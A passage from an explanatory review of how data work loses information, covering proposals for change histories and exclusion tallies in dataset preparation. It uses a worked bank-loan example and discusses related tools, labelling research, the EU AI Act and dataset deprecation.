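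If 80 applicants in the final file all had the same income, an analyst might guess that somebody had filled in the median. But the analyst could not tell which of those incomes, if any, were real, or what the deleted records had contained.

Code is a less reliable record when people write it by trial and error. PyVideo's *Notebook Archaeology*, a summary of a talk about Jupyter files, points out that analysts repeat, reorder and remove cells, so the saved notebook often lacks the full history. Some of that history may survive in separate session logs. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (2024) describes a system that saves every cell a worker runs, along with its result, and can reconstruct the order of operations from this log. Notebook users can therefore avoid losing the history, at least if they start logging beforehand.

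A complete log may still be hard to use. Myers, Kery and colleagues (2019) observe in *Towards Effective Foraging by Data Scientists to Find Past Analysis Choices* that even data scientists who keep logs struggle to make sense of many overlapping versions of code and results. This supports Muller and Strohmayer's qualification about "practical terms", since a team with a deadline may never find a decision that is on record.

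The bank loses other information even if it keeps its files and code. Comparing two versions of a spreadsheet can show that somebody changed an income by hand, but not whether they were correcting a typing error or guessing. If the bank stored only the winning label, the officers' individual votes are gone. Nobody can tell from the original file or the code why the second analyst chose that outlier rule. Ordinary software has the same problem, since a reader can see from source code what a function does but often not why somebody wrote it that way.

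The claim of irreversibility is therefore too broad for data work in general. A team cannot recover reasons or discarded votes that nobody wrote down, but whether it can recover deleted records and overwritten values depends largely on what its organisation keeps. If a bank deletes its original files after each project, its analysts' changes become irreversible, even if the analysts were careful. Makovska and colleagues similarly draw on social research that treats forgetting as something institutions organise, as well as something that happens in individual minds.

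## Keeping a record of changes to data, from the 2022 proposals to 2026

Muller and Strohmayer end their paper by proposing that software for preparing data include a history of every change and a running count of who is dropping out of the dataset. They sketch both ideas in a few paragraphs and did not build either.

### A history of changes

The first proposal would attach a change history to a dataframe, the table in which data workers usually hold their data. The software would log each change, along with an automatic signature of the worker who made it, where that is safe. Sometimes the worker could also attach a reason. For the bank's file, three entries might look like this:

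| Item | Before | After | Changed by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 212, income | blank | 40,000 (estimate) | Analyst 1 | Median of all applicants |
| Record 618 | in the file | removed | Analyst 2 | Income beyond the outlier limit |
| Record 733, good risk? | yes, yes, no | yes | Team lead | Majority vote |

With this history, the next analyst could find all 80 estimated incomes, restore the 30 deleted records, and treat a label decided by a split vote more cautiously than a unanimous one. Software could fill in every column except the last, which gives the reason for each change. Few of the notebooks that Rule and colleagues read explained any reasoning, so an optional field for reasons would probably often stay empty.

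In 2024, Muller expanded the idea into three kinds of feature. Versioning would let people recover earlier states of the data. Annotation would record who made each change, when, what they did, why, and what uncertainties remain. Social features would let people search and pool their knowledge across the steps of preparation. The note on uncertainty is a useful addition because the first analyst could write, for example, that the median is a poor guess for seasonal workers, which the reason "median of all applicants" doesn't convey.

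### A running tally of who is excluded

In the second proposal, a worker would choose a few attributes to watch, such as race, gender identity or home ownership. As the worker cleaned the data, the software would count how many records from each group were kept and how many were removed, and would warn the worker if exclusions passed a limit they had set. Muller and Strohmayer point out that people might otherwise discover such a pattern only after preparing the data or training the model, if at all.

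In the loan example, the outlier rule keeps 80 of the 100 applicants in group B (80%) and 890 of the other 900 (98.9%). If the analyst had asked for a warning when any group fell below 90%, it would have appeared at the eleventh deletion from B. A warning based on the "four-fifths rule", which US regulators use to screen hiring decisions for possible discrimination, would not have appeared. The threshold under that rule is a rate less than 80% of another group's, and B's rate is 81% of everyone else's.

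The result also depends on what the software counts. If it counts records, an estimated income counts the same as a real one. If it counted only real incomes, B would have kept 40 of 60 (67%) and everyone else 850 of 860 (98.8%), which clearly fails the four-fifths test. Muller and Strohmayer allow for counting "other outcomes" besides inclusions and exclusions, but don't specify any.

They expect the tool to take minimal effort to set up. This seems optimistic, because the bank would need to know who belongs to B, and the analyst would need to suspect in advance that B was at risk. The tally would have missed the applicants whose names the bank's software couldn't read, unless somebody had thought to watch for names.

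Still, the problem it addresses seems to be common. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on data labelling, cites a finding that 42% of experiments excluded minorities during data preparation by dropping categories with few members, and evidence that an automatic filter for image datasets disproportionately removed LGBTQ+ people and older women. A tally would have shown both patterns during the work, although people who drop small categories on purpose might ignore it.

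### What existing tools can do

Muller and Strohmayer overlook a good deal of database research when they say that researchers had paid less attention to the history, or provenance, of individual records. In a 2001 paper that they cite on the provenance of datasets, Buneman, Khanna and Tan had already examined which source records explain a given result and where each value came from. Chapman, Missier and colleagues went further in *Capturing and Querying Fine-grained Provenance of Preprocessing Pipelines in Data Science* (2020), showing how to record what common preparation steps, including imputation, do to individual values.

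A tool much like the tally also existed before the 2022 paper. Grafberger, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2021) describe it, under the name mlinspect, in *Lightweight Inspection of Data Preprocessing in Native Machine Learning Pipelines*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The analyst runs ordinary preparation code and names the groups to watch.
2. The tool intercepts each operation, such as a filter or a join, and builds a map of how the data flow from one to the next.
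3. It attaches a note of group membership to each row and carries the note forward, even if a later step deletes the column that identified the group.
4. It compares each group's share before and after every operation, and flags any change beyond a set limit.

In the bank's file, B's share falls from 10% to 8.2% at the outlier rule, a relative drop of about 17.5%. A limit of 10% would flag the rule, but a limit of 20% would not. Because mlinspect follows operations in code, it would miss rows an analyst deleted by hand in a spreadsheet. Manual edits to single records were one of Muller and Strohmayer's main concerns, and the research tools cover them least well. These tools also cannot work out an analyst's reasons.

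Researchers have also tested whether warnings change what data scientists do. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde* (2024), Harrison, Bryson and colleagues describe a notebook extension that traces data through an analyst's code and warns about missing data, protected characteristics and variables that may stand in for those characteristics. They asked 51 data scientists to build loan-decision models. Some got warnings throughout, some only at the end and some not at all. The warnings made participants more likely to deal with missing data and less likely to use protected characteristics as predictors.

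This is encouraging for the tally, which also depends on people responding to a warning. But participants did a single task in an online experiment, and an analyst who sees similar warnings every day may start to dismiss them.

### Research on labels since 2022

For labels, a change history would mean keeping every annotator's answer as well as the team's final choice. Munir and colleagues argue for this based on 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that majority voting treats disagreement as noise and so silences minority views, especially on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic. In one study they cite, changing the mix of people on a simulated jury of annotators altered 14% of the toxicity decisions.

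The review also describes a "documentation debt", in which annotators make many small decisions, such as how to crop an image or what to do with a near miss, and nobody records them. Munir and colleagues recommend that annotators log these decisions and their reasons, which is close to Muller and Strohmayer's first proposal. They also argue that labels go out of date as social attitudes change, so records should include the date of each label.

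They also found that annotators increasingly check labels suggested by a model instead of writing their own, and tend to accept plausible suggestions. The 2022 paper did not discuss this practice. If the bank's loan officers worked this way, three "yes" votes might reflect three independent judgments of the applicant, or three people accepting the same suggestion. A useful history would have to show which had happened.

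The review is a better guide to these arguments than to how common the problems are. More than half of its papers (187) come from CHI and CSCW, two conferences on how people use and work with computers. Only 18 come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference whose papers the reviewers filtered more strictly. Their search terms also included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which critics of standard labelling are more likely to use than its defenders.

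*Position* appeared in 2026 at ICML, another major machine learning conference. One of its examples is a popular dataset that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its compilers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class and kept no record of which ones they were. This was a sensible precaution for people who eat mushrooms, but researchers studying which features indicate poison can no longer tell which mushrooms were known to be poisonous.

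In another example, a team trained a model to sort images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. When the team merged the labels into five broader types, a new model reached 92%. But a mission planner choosing a landing site may need some of the distinctions lost in the merging, so the higher score doesn't show that the broader labels were better. *Position* recommends building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results, much as a multiverse analysis compares different ways of preparing data.

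### What standards and law require

In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons introduced Croissant, a format for describing datasets. Its extension for responsible AI has fields for how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data and how they filled in missing values. The bank could use these fields to state that analysts had replaced missing incomes with the median. But the fields describe the dataset as a whole, so a correct entry could still leave out that half of B's remaining incomes were estimates.

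The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more demanding. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to have appropriate practices for managing data, covering where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what assumptions they made. Providers must also look for possible biases and gaps in the data. An annex on technical documentation mentions labelling procedures and methods for detecting outliers.

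The bank would therefore have to describe its outlier rule, but the Act does not explicitly require a log of the 30 records the rule removed. These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

The Act also affects the tally, which requires data on who belongs to which group. As adopted, Article 10 lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A bank could therefore keep a tally for a while, but not a permanent file of every applicant's ethnicity in case a question came up later.

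### How others have used the paper

The 2022 paper received an honourable mention for best paper at CHI. By April 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed about 41 works that cited it. Makovska and colleagues, among others, use its argument. They treat forgetting as a regular practice at every stage of data work and cite both of Muller's papers on the risk that forgetting underrepresented perspectives reproduces injustice.

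Munir and colleagues cite the paper only briefly, when discussing documentation debt, though their wider argument has a lot in common with it. They also cite Muller's 2021 study of labelling. *Position* cites only the 2021 study, even though the mushroom dataset would be a good example of forgettance.

Strohmayer and Muller continued the work in *Data-ing and Un-Data-ing* (2023), a short exploratory essay that treats "data" as a verb. People use data to shape a model, but they also change the data to suit the model. Muller has since been working with Morrison on a paper containing a set of "parables" about data work. Each uses an episode from the history of science to illustrate a practice and its possible problems, and suggests a better way of working. They call the general idea "data attention". Reviewers asked them to strengthen the analysis of data attention, and they planned to resubmit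 the paper during 2026.

### Objections to keeping a record

The most obvious objection is that documentation takes work. *Position* agrees, but argues that people need it to use a dataset properly. It cites a case in which researchers trained a model on public MRI scans without knowing how the scans had been processed. The processing had made the task artificially easy, and performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans.

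That case shows that missing records can cause serious problems, but the person who saves time by not writing them often isn't the one who has to deal with those problems later. Automatic logging would reduce the burden, but organisations would probably still reward work on models more than record-keeping. Someone would also still have to explain the reasons for changes, and the time this takes would vary a lot. One sentence could explain a rule that removes 30 outliers, but 30 corrections by hand might need 30 separate explanations.

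A detailed history could also be used to monitor workers. Muller and Strohmayer want their tools to support "transparency but not surveillance". They suggest that workers could see which changes were their own, while colleagues and managers would see only that somebody had changed the data.

Anonymity is only a partial safeguard. If the bank has one analyst who handles missing incomes, everyone knows who chose the median. Anonymity also makes the record less useful, because the next worker can't ask whoever made a change why they made it. And it is hard to reconcile with Muller and Strohmayer's complaint about not knowing who cleaned the data. Muller's 2024 list includes who made each change and doesn't repeat the safeguard. One compromise would be to give each worker a code name and let only an independent auditor see the real names, though workers would then have to trust the auditor.

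The concern about surveillance is realistic. Munir and colleagues describe employers who monitor annotators' faces and brainwaves, and annotators who guess what a client wants for fear of losing pay. Workers who expect a manager to read their reasons may write whatever is easiest to defend.

A full history can also conflict with the need to delete data to protect people. If an applicant asks the bank to erase a record, versioning could preserve it. Makovska and colleagues note that a deletion already has to cover copies, caches and other data derived from the original, and a change history would add one more place to check. Neither the 2022 proposals nor the 2024 list explains how to handle such a request when a history is kept.

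Removing data without leaving a record also causes problems. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) examines six well-known datasets that their creators withdrew or partly removed after criticism. Three disappeared from their websites with no explanation posted there. One was MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of face images that Microsoft took down in 2019. Somebody uploaded it to another site less than two months later, and researchers went on to use its data in hundreds of papers.

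Luccioni and colleagues propose that creators publish a report when they withdraw a dataset, and that a central repository track which datasets are no longer fit to use. The bank could do something similar for single records by noting in its change history that it erased a record on a certain date at the applicant's request, without keeping the applicant's name or income. Analysts would then know why the file had shrunk.

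For some people, even that note would reveal too much. An entry showing that the Afghan translator had removed his papers could have put him in as much danger as the papers themselves.
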